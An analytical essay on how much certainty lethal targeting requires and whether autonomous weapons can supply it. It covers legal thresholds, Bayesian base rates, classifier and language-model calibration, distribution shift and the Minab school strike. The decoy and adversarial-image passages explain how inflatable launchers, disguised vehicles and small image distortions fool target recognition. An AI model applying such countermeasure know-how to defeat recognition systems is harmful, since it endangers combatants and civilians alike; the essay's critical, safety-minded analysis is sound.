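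He keeps the first tier low because armies often fire at places where nobody has seen the enemy. If the enemy's doctrine and known positions suggest that its artillery is behind a certain ridge, a commander may shell the ridge. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would end this practice, and hesitation can let the other side take the initiative. A hunch alone is still not enough to justify an attack on any target.

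The third tier seems low compared with the action threshold. "More likely than not" means anything over 50%, which implies that wrongly killing a civilian is no worse than leaving a fighter alone. Corn presents it as a minimum and accepts that the standard may rise with practice. If a civilian is in the act of shooting, the evidence will far exceed 50%. The low threshold matters more when an attacker has to infer a person's role from their habits, as with someone who fights occasionally and goes home in between.

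Corn demands more information about civilians because they seldom take part in fighting and because attacking one by mistake puts a life at risk. In the formula, only the risk to life raises the threshold. The rarity of civilian fighters lowers p, so an attacker needs more evidence to reach the same threshold. Corn's scheme covers both reasons because he measures information, and how much of it a commander needs depends on how sure she is at the start and how sure she has to become.

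The first tier would be hard to hand to a machine, because Corn relies on a commander's experience to turn a modest fact into a reasonable suspicion. A classifier's score could serve as the fact, but the experience would have to come from elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* makes a similar point about recommendation software, that a commander who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources.

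### Why most lawyers will not name a percentage

Schmitt and Schauss, both military law specialists, reject Corn's tiers in favour of a direct comparison. They would allow more uncertainty about a more valuable target, and write the test for a lawful attack like this:

V(DE) × P(DE) > V(UH) × P(UH)

The left side contains the value of the effect the attacker wants and the probability of achieving it. The right side contains the value of the unintended harm to civilians if the target is misidentified and the probability of that harm. In one example, forces want to disrupt an insurgent group by killing its commander, who may be in a certain building. The probability of success depends on the chance that he is there, the chance that the weapon will kill him, and how much his death would disrupt the group. Live video of him entering the building gives more certainty that he is there than a source's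 report from several days ago.

If the weapon is equally likely to destroy what it hits whether or not the identification is right, the inequality reduces to the action threshold, with M now equal to the value of disrupting the group multiplied by the degree to which the commander's death would disrupt it. If W and M are both 20, the threshold is 50%. If the group could soon replace the commander, so that his death had only a quarter of the effect, M would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 80%. If instead the weapon has a 50% chance of destroying the bunker the attackers think they see, but a 90% chance of destroying the building if it is actually a house, the original 50% threshold rises to 64%.

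Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their inequality mechanically. They say no one can put a number on the value of an attack's effect or calculate precisely how certain it is, although competent commanders usually have a sense of both. They also dislike the term "positive identification" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty that the law does not set. Under Red Cross guidance from 2009, the acceptable level of doubt likewise depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians.

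The formula supports the lawyers' refusal to set a single threshold, because a universal 95% rule would leave the ship undefended and a universal 2% rule would let the drone attack buses. But software that fires at some scores and not at others has to contain a cut-off or something equivalent. Engineers building an autonomous weapon therefore have to get a number from somebody, even though lawyers can leave it to a reasonable commander.

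Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, addresses designers in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025). He imagines a drone that identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He thinks this error rate looks unacceptable at first, because destroying one vehicle brings only a modest advantage. To reduce the risk, he would fly the drone at night, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, and fit it with a smaller munition in towns.

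Flying at night lowers W, because a bus is then unlikely to have children on board. Keeping away from schools means the drone meets fewer buses, so a vehicle it identifies as a target is more likely to be one. The smaller munition reduces C, the harm to bystanders. These restrictions might make the drone lawful to use without a better classifier, but only if its designers had given operators a way to set them.

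Adil Haque, a legal philosopher whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, would require an attacker always to have a reasonable belief, backed by evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence on the other side. No military advantage could lower this minimum. Haque also holds that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing someone who may go on to kill one. He would therefore require more than the minimum belief from a soldier who thinks three armed men are about to attack a similar number of people, before shooting them. In the formula, W exceeds M even when the number of lives on each side is the same. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings in ideas from outside the law, although they still need a source for the value of W in their own formula.

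### The case against delegating at any level of certainty

Everything so far assumes that some amount of information would be enough. Many opponents of autonomous weapons deny this for the deliberate killing of people. One version of their argument concerns responsibility:

1. Deliberately killing a person is permissible only if someone who can answer for it has decided that this person may be killed.
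2. Only a moral agent, a being that can understand reasons and bear blame, can answer for a killing.
3. A machine is not a moral agent.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person to attack, no moral agent has made a decision about that person.

The conclusion is that such a weapon must not kill people, however accurate it is. Setting W very high in the formula would not capture this objection. At a probability of 100%, a wrongful strike is impossible, so the formula would permit the attack for any W, but the attack would still be wrong under this argument.

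The ICRC holds that legal obligations and ethical responsibilities rest on human beings and "must not be outsourced to software". Under this position, commanders can use software to inform their decisions, but a person must judge, for example, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually dispute the claim that nobody decided to kill. They say the commander chose the target type, area and time, and can be held responsible for what the weapon does within those limits. If someone must decide about each victim, then it also seems wrong to shell a ridge where nobody has seen the enemy, which the law allows. An opponent can reply that the gunners at least chose that ridge at that moment, whereas a weapon searching a district for a day selects among people its commander has never considered. The responsibility argument therefore seems weak against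 a weapon sent at one known position for a few minutes, and stronger against one that searches for individuals over a wide area.

A commander who can answer for a decision can still get it wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

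Ramos thinks that AI might have spotted contradictions in the information that day, but he would not let it decide. He argues that soldiers in close combat have to infer intent from context, while a computer compares patterns of pixels. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, so he does not claim that a machine may never decide to kill. His own mistake also shows that a person who can judge may still be wrong, even when several sources agree.

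A second version of the argument is based on respect for the person targeted. On this view, whoever decides to kill even an enemy soldier owes him recognition as a human being, including the possibility of mercy. Software can match him to a pattern but cannot recognise him in this way, so letting it decide treats him as an object. The objection applies even if he is a lawful target and the attack would certainly hit nobody else.

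Critics reply that a missile crew firing at coordinates does not recognise its victims either. It is also hard to explain why respect for a soldier should outweigh the lives of civilians if a machine would kill fewer of them. Heller (2023) argues that machines will obey the law better than people, and includes a section on the limits of such duty-based arguments. Someone who accepts the respect argument can say that the missile crew could still have refused, and that some acts are wrong even when they save lives. But if machines did make fewer mistakes, this person would have to accept more civilian deaths in order to keep to the principle.

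The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but for those aimed at objects such as tanks it proposes limits on how long, where and on what scale forces may use them. There is a practical reason for this distinction, even though a tank's crew die just as surely when the weapon targets the vehicle. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a soldier stops being a lawful target if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian may be a target only while taking part in hostilities. A weapon aimed at people has to detect these changes. This reason would weaken if machines became good at detecting them, but the arguments from responsibility and respect would not.

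According to NDTV, the revised American targeting doctrine says that exclusive reliance on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

### Weaknesses in the formula

Even for decisions where there could be enough information, the formula works only if W and M are measured on the same scale. Some delegates at the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I likewise objected that the proportionality rule compared things with no common measure. They feared that attackers could always claim enough military advantage to override the protection of civilians. In nuclear warning, where either error could kill millions, any figures for W and M would be almost arbitrary.

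A commander has to either fire or hold back, and both choices imply a judgment about how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed threat, even if she refuses to compare them. If she attacks at 80% certainty, she is acting as if a wrongful strike were at most four times as bad as a missed threat, and it is reasonable to ask whether she believes that. She doesn't need an exact ratio. If she is sure only that a wrongful strike is between 5 and 50 times as bad, her threshold for attacking is between 83% and 98%. A 60% identification is then too weak and a 99% identification is strong enough, whatever the true ratio. She has to think harder about the ratio only if her certainty falls between those limits.

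A more serious problem is that the attacker chooses both numbers, while civilians bear W. Modirzadeh (2025) describes military lawyers preparing for large-scale war who want to avoid what they see as unsustainable limits on commanders, because the war might threaten their country's survival. M can then seem so large that almost any suspicion justifies an attack. This reasoning mistakenly counts the harm of losing the war as the harm of missing each target. Schmitt and Schauss value a target by the actual effect of attacking it, so a command post with backup communications is worth less than one without. Similarly, under the proportionality rule, only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts.

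These limits on M do not stop an attacker from setting W too low. The US military has killed hundreds of non-combatants since it gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. This does not prove that the cuts caused the deaths, since the country also went to war with Iran in that period. But people who estimate harm to civilians are one of the few checks inside the attacking force against setting W too low, and the civilians at risk have no say in it.

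Finally, the formula applies to one attack at a time, and small risks add up. Suppose drones make 1,000 attacks, each exactly at the 20/21 threshold. On average, they would destroy about 952 launchers and 48 other vehicles. The commander counts each wrongful strike as 20 times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, so by her own measure the harm cancels out the gain, even though every attack met her standard.

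The risks may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If each drone attack near a village carries an independent 1% chance of wrongly striking it, the village has an 87% chance of being wrongly struck at least once in 200 attacks. Autonomous weapons make such repeated risk more likely because they can make attacks cheaper and faster. A force that raises its certainty from 95% to 99% cuts its errors per attack to a fifth, but if it then attacks five times as often, it hits as many wrong targets as before.

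## What a machine's confidence figure is worth

A commander who must be 95% sure before the drone attacks needs much more than software that recognises 95% of launchers, because launchers are rare on the road the drone patrols.

### One report and several

Suppose the drone passes 1,000 vehicles. The base rate is 1 in 50, so 20 of them are launchers and 980 are not. The software flags 19 of the 20 launchers (95%) and 49 of the 980 other vehicles (5%). Of the 68 flagged vehicles, 19 are launchers, so a flagged vehicle has a 28% chance of being a launcher.

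This chance depends on the share of vehicles on the road that are launchers, as well as on the software. A flag would be right 95% of the time if half the vehicles were launchers, but less than 2% of the time if one in 1,000 were. The manufacturer can't put the figure in the manual, because it doesn't know where the army will fly the drone.

A second look can help a great deal. Before any report, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 49. A launcher is 19 times as likely to be flagged as another vehicle (95% against 5%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 19. This holds only if the looks are independent, meaning that an error on one look does not make an error on the next more likely.

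| Positive reports | Odds of a launcher | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 19 to 49 | 28% |
| Two | 361 to 49 | 88% |
| Three | 6,859 to 49 | 99.3% |

Two independent reports would still leave the commander short of 95%, and three would be enough.

Three frames taken a second apart by the same camera are not three independent looks. If the software mistook a long lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher, the lorry will look much the same a second later. When later looks only repeat the first error, they add no information and the probability stays at 28%. Most real cases probably fall between full independence and full repetition. If a second look would still flag 95% of the launchers, but also half of the vehicles wrongly flagged the first time, a second report raises the probability only to 42%.

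A radar return, or a view from the other side of the road, is more likely to expose the mistake. But two classifiers that learned from the same photographs may fail on the same lorry. Engineers have to measure how often errors repeat, because software that multiplies the odds by 19 for every frame would report 99.3% confidence after three frames of the same tarpaulin.

### Calibration

Recognition software usually gives a separate confidence figure for each object, perhaps 93% for one vehicle and 61% for the next. American officers have wanted such figures for years. In a 2019 Breaking Defense article, *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, Brigadier General Ross Coffman suggested that "any information that the machine is telling us should come with a confidence factor".

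The confidence figure is useful to a commander only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Of all the vehicles that the software calls launchers with 80% confidence, about 80% should be launchers. A single vehicle can't show whether the figure is calibrated, because even if it is, about 20% of these vehicles will be something else, such as a lorry.

Engineers therefore test calibration on many labelled cases. They group the software's answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With invented results for 400 test vehicles:

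| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 65% | 15 points |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points |

The average gap is (100 × 5 + 100 × 15 + 200 × 15) / 400, or 12.5 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error and write it as 0.125.

The result depends on where the engineers draw the group boundaries. Suppose one group runs from 90% to 100% and contains 100 answers at 91%, all of them right, and 100 answers at 99%, of which 90 are right. The average confidence and the share correct are both 95%, so the measured gap is zero, although every figure is off by nine points. Software can also be well calibrated and still be useless. If the drone gave every vehicle on the road a 2% chance of being a launcher, its figures would match the base rate exactly, but it would never find a launcher.

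Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Engineers often train and test a classifier on roughly equal numbers of targets and other objects, because a realistic sample would contain too few targets. If a figure of 95% is correct in an evenly split test, the evidence favours a launcher by 19 to 1. On the road, where the odds of a launcher are 1 to 49 before that evidence is counted, the same evidence gives a probability of 28%.

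### Why networks are overconfident

A neural network that classifies images produces a raw score for each label, and a formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Training penalises the network less as the probability it gives the correct label rises, including from 99% to 99.9%. So even after the network labels all its training pictures correctly, further training can reduce the penalty by making the scores more extreme. The percentages then reflect how well the network fits pictures it has already seen, and they are higher than its accuracy on new ones.

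The most common correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, called the temperature. They choose the temperature that brings confidence closest to the actual results on labelled pictures kept out of training. If the raw scores are 4 for "launcher" and 0 for "lorry", the software gives 98% confidence for a launcher. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls to 88%. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the software makes the same mistakes but reports lower confidence.

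### What recent models do

Armed forces are also buying software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe products that makers advertise for identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence and drafting plans. A user can ask such a model for its confidence in an answer, and it will write a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the model learned from text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right.

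The confidence figures that language models give are too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Their average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and mostly underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and gave the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but under 10% of the guesses were that close. This limits the figures' military use, because a commander most needs them to be accurate in hard cases.

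Models also differ a lot from one another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while a smaller model from the same Gemini generation scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the best two had the same score to three decimal places, so the worse models are better evidence that a more accurate model isn't always better calibrated.

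Newer models still have this problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high, although they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled. The selection may explain part of the excess, because choosing problems by stated confidence favours those where the confidence is too high. A system that nominates its own targets selects them in much the same way.

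Recalibration can turn a model's confidence figures into better probabilities if they rank its answers roughly correctly, but some models' figures barely rank them at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked simply for a percentage give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more accurate signal inside the models it studied, almost unrelated to the percentage they write, and used it to correct that percentage. An army can make this correction only if it has access to the model's internal workings.

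Models that answer questions about pictures are closer to the drone's task. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that having them reason before answering usually made the probabilities they assigned to their answers less reliable. In one case the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. A better measure was how often a model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question several times. Reasoning improved the calibration of that measure in all 16 comparisons. The tarpaulin problem can still affect it, because the repeated answers all come from the same model and the same picture.

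Training can lower the calibration error without making each confidence figure reflect the evidence, which is what a commander cares about. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined models trained to give better-calibrated percentages and found that the percentages still had little connection with the visual evidence. A model could become better calibrated by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Its percentages would then be right on average, but the figure for a particular vehicle would depend little on what the camera had picked up. None of these studies used military targets, so they show how a confidence figure can fail but don't measure any weapon's failure rate.

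### Conformal prediction

Software can also output a set of possible labels instead of one label and a percentage. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the set so that it contains the right label at least a chosen share of the time. For a share of 90%, the steps are:

1. Engineers set aside 99 labelled vehicles that they did not use in training.
2. For each vehicle, they take the probability that the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. A high result means the classifier did badly.
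3. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new vehicle, the software lists every label for which 1 minus the probability is 0.85 or less. In other words, it lists every label with a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives a new vehicle 70% for launcher, 25% for lorry and 5% for bus, the output is "launcher or lorry". If it gives 97% for launcher, the output is "launcher" alone. Designers could let the drone attack only when "launcher" is the sole output.

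The guarantee comes from ranking the new vehicle's result for its true label among the other 99. If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the rest, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the cut-off, and the true label is in the set. This holds even if the classifier is poor or its percentages are not calibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

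But the 90% applies to all vehicles together. Because 98% of the vehicles on the road are not launchers, the software could leave "launcher" off the list for every real launcher and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can prevent this by setting separate cut-offs for launchers and for other vehicles. Even then, a 95% guarantee for each group would allow the software to output "launcher" alone for 95% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. Because launchers are so rare, that output would be right 28% of the time.

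The counting argument also fails if new vehicles do not resemble the 99 the engineers set aside. An army's labelled pictures of enemy launchers may date from peacetime, and the enemy will have changed its paint, its routes and perhaps its launchers by the time the drone meets them.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it now operates in. A clear military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers first gave an experimental target recogniser data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the software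 was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence figure was 90%.

A commander who read the 90% would have thought it met most of the thresholds in the earlier examples, but the true figure was too low for nearly all of them. Recalibrating the software on pictures from the first sensor would not have helped. The engineers needed labelled pictures from the second sensor, and with enough of those they could have trained the software on them. Simpson gave round numbers and no sample size, so the case is better evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses than of how often this happens. He was talking about a test, though Military Times later described the 25% as a result in "real conditions".

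More data would fix many such failures. Companies developing driverless cars routinely collect it, and can photograph pedestrians from every angle and in every kind of weather. Armies have plenty of overhead imagery but few close or side views of Chinese and Russian missiles, so some developers generate artificial pictures to fill the gaps. These help only as far as they resemble what the drone's camera will record.

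Terrain causes the same problem. Maven, the US military's system for finding targets in satellite and other data, correctly identified about 60% of objects in tests, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Its training data came largely from deserts and its success rate fell elsewhere, though the summary does not give by how much. Probasco and colleagues note that software trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, for example, would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. They warn that operators can't always see that performance has dropped, and want developers to test systems in different conditions and tell users where the systems do badly.

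Small drones have an additional problem, since their computers may only have room for a compressed model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests compact models on degraded images, notes that researchers have hardly studied how compression affects calibration. It also cites an earlier finding that models can give nearly 100% confidence to objects that are not in the picture. An army that calibrates the full model before compressing it would have to repeat the calibration on the compressed version, preferably with degraded images, such as those taken with rain on the lens.

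### Decoys and deception

An enemy, unlike bad weather, will look for the software's weaknesses. If the enemy adds 40 inflatable launchers to the 1,000 vehicles along the road, and the software flags decoys as readily as real launchers, it will flag 38 of the decoys on the first look. The chance that a flagged object is a real launcher then drops from 28% to 18% (19 of 106).

More looks no longer solve the problem. Two looks raise the figure to 32% and three raise it to 33%, where it stays, because the software has by then ruled out nearly all the lorries and can't tell the 20 launchers from the 40 decoys. If the software still treats each report as independent and ignores the decoys, it will show 99.3% after the third look. The drone needs a different kind of evidence, such as heat from an engine, but the enemy may put a heater in the decoy.

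Hitting a decoy usually wastes a munition and reveals the drone's position. A wrongful strike is more likely when the enemy instead disguises launchers as civilian lorries. If the army responds by making the software flag more lorries, civilian drivers bear the risk.

An enemy can also alter an image in ways people would not notice. Breaking Defense shows a picture of a panda that software identified correctly, then labelled an ape after researchers distorted the image by less than 1%. It is much easier to alter a digital file this way than a lorry that a moving camera sees from changing angles. But a commander can learn very little about this threat from a calibration test, because the test gives an average over the cases the engineers collected, while the enemy needs to find only one pattern that works and can then paint it on every vehicle.

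### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

Designers can add a check that rejects unfamiliar images before the drone acts on the classifier's answer. The simplest check rejects any image for which the classifier's confidence is low. This would have helped little in the Air Force test, where most of the classifier's answers were wrong. If its average confidence was 90%, fewer than half the images could have scored below 80%, so a check with a threshold of 80% would have passed more than half of them.

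A more elaborate check compares the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer with the same numbers for the training pictures, and rejects an image that is too far from all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 1,000 vehicles on the road are of kinds missing from the training data, and that the check rejects 80% of unfamiliar vehicles and 5% of familiar ones. It catches 40 of the 50 unfamiliar vehicles and lets 10 through to the classifier, which must give each one a label it already has. It also rejects about 48 familiar vehicles, so more than half of its alarms are false. A stricter setting would let fewer unfamiliar vehicles through but reject more familiar ones.

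The 80% would itself come from a test on whatever unfamiliar vehicles the engineers thought to include. A good decoy is likely to pass, because it closely resembles the launchers in the training data.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

Past performance is an even weaker guide when software forecasts or plans. Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, points out that an analyst can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data. Nobody can check beforehand whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, the result may not show whether the plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have worked by coincidence.

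Pfaff, a retired army colonel and philosopher, therefore proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the place where it operates. He divides this fit into three parts:

- **Representational fit** concerns the picture of the battlefield. His measures include whether the picture is accurate and at the right level of detail, how well the system finds anomalies, and whether it shows the limits of its own information, for example by tracking how often new inputs fall outside the training data.
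- **Inferential fit** concerns explanations. If armoured vehicles are unusually far apart, staff would list rival explanations, including the possibility that nothing is going on, and score how well each one accounts for the evidence. They would also ask whether an explanation is consistent with what they already know, and whether it is strong enough to meet the commander's action threshold.
- **Adaptive fit**, which Pfaff treats together with the quality of output, concerns what happens over time. Staff would judge the decisions that the system supported, see whether it improved after feedback, and rescore every measure in each cycle to follow the trend.

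For detecting anomalies, he suggests the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the system flags. The launcher software has a precision of 28% and a recall of 95%, so its F1 score is 0.43. That is a better warning than "95% accurate", but the F1 score gives false alarms and missed threats equal weight. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed threat needs to see precision separately.

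Most of the other measures have no scale or pass mark, and people would have to score them. Pfaff accepts that the measure tied to the commander's threshold may be subjective. He also counts a fit as good enough if it is better than any competitor's. A force could meet this standard and still hit many buses, though the standard makes sense for outmanoeuvring an enemy.

He may give up too early on checking forecasts. A single prediction that the enemy will cross a river by Thursday can't show whether 70% was the right figure, but several hundred such predictions can, just as several hundred vehicles can. Probasco and colleagues add that some uncertainty will remain however much data the software has. Endless tosses would show that a coin is fair without helping anyone predict the next one, and an opponent's next move can be similarly unpredictable. A well-calibrated forecast would then stay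 close to 50%, and a commander should be suspicious of a figure of 95%.

### How well calibrated people are

A defender of the machines can reply, with good evidence, that people are badly calibrated too. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time.

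The officials were more prone to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements to which they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, compared with an error of 33 points for statements to which they gave a 90% chance. An officer with the same tendency would be too ready to identify a vehicle as a launcher. Overall, 68% of the officials had worse Brier scores than if they had answered 50% every time, and 96% would have done better by being less certain about everything. Temperature scaling makes the same correction to a network.

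Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not. The reading helped, but both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.250.

This evidence doesn't show that machines are better calibrated than officers. The officials' 33-point gap falls between the nine points that Michael and colleagues found in language models and the 65 points in the Air Force test, but the three groups of questions have almost nothing in common. Friedman's questions didn't involve identifying vehicles, and he measured quick intuitions, which people can revise when they have time. He cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. They were doing their job, presumably with more care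 than people give to a survey. An officer with 20 seconds to approve each target is probably more like the officials answering the survey.

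## What the data leave out

A perfectly calibrated system can still miss a fact that should stop an attack, because it computes its confidence only from the data it has.

Suppose an air force has a list of 1,000 buildings recorded as military, and 970 of them still are. Software that gives every building a 97% chance of being military is perfectly calibrated. A commander who requires a probability of at least 95% would attack them all, including the 30 that are no longer military.

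The 97% averages good records and poor ones. Staff have checked 800 of the records in the past year, and 796 of those are right. Of the other 200, which are older, only 174 are right. If the software takes age into account, its confidence rises to 99.5% for the recent records and falls to 87% for the old ones, which is too low for an attack.

Staff could then look for signs that the 200 buildings with old records have changed. Suppose a search of maps and websites finds a school, clinic or shop at 20 of the 26 buildings that are no longer military, and wrongly reports one at two of the 174 that still are. A building where the search finds something has a 9% chance of being military (2 of 22). A building where it finds nothing has a 97% chance (172 of 178). The software is calibrated at each stage, but at the first stage it would have approved attacks on 20 buildings that a search could have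 ruled out.

### The school at Minab

The US military made a mistake of this kind on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Those figures come from the fullest public account, a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives different death tolls from Amnesty International (156 people, including 120 children) and Iranian state media (at least 168 children and 14 teachers).

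The site had once been part of a base belonging to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite pictures show a single compound in 2013, but a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance, in 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (TimesLIVE, 2026) says that after the strike Reuters found the school's website, which had dozens of photographs of its pupils, and its entry in a local business listing. The school belonged to a network affiliated with the Guard, but that did not make it a military target.

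A stray missile is an unlikely explanation. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring compound were the only places hit within five kilometres over three days. The Washington Post reported that the school building was on an American target list (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, according to Bloomberg's earlier report, which the Los Angeles Times ran in June as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database, which still listed it as a Guard facility.

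The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The public knows about it only from officials and others who spoke anonymously, and some of their accounts are hard to reconcile.

### How the target passed review

The targeting database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. Congress's audit office reported in 2020 that it was "unable to meet current needs", but the database's replacement is years behind schedule. Under the targeting doctrine of April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can put a school on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

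The military's target-development platform displayed alerts that old information needed to be verified again, but commanders set them aside, according to a CNN report relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including the Guard site next to the school, was more than ten years old. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders had acted for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

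Bloomberg's June report is harder to reconcile with this. It says that target vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target, is optional under the doctrine, but that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, did vet targets before the war. The vetting may have missed the school, or it may not have covered every old record.

Commanders were in a hurry because the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, the software platform the military now uses to plan and coordinate strikes. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare's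 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often have a different idea of what such software does. Because some users expected Maven to flag bad data, each side could assume that finding the fault was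 the other's job, and nobody had to look for it.

No public source shows that software chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express notes in its summary of the reporting. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says AI's role in this strike is uncertain. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human analysts. Semafor adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have prevented it. That may be true of software instructed to search, but Maven was in use, and no account suggests that it found the school's website.

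No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not compulsory, and included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials attributed the lack of a review partly to these cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

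### The inquiry and the legal findings

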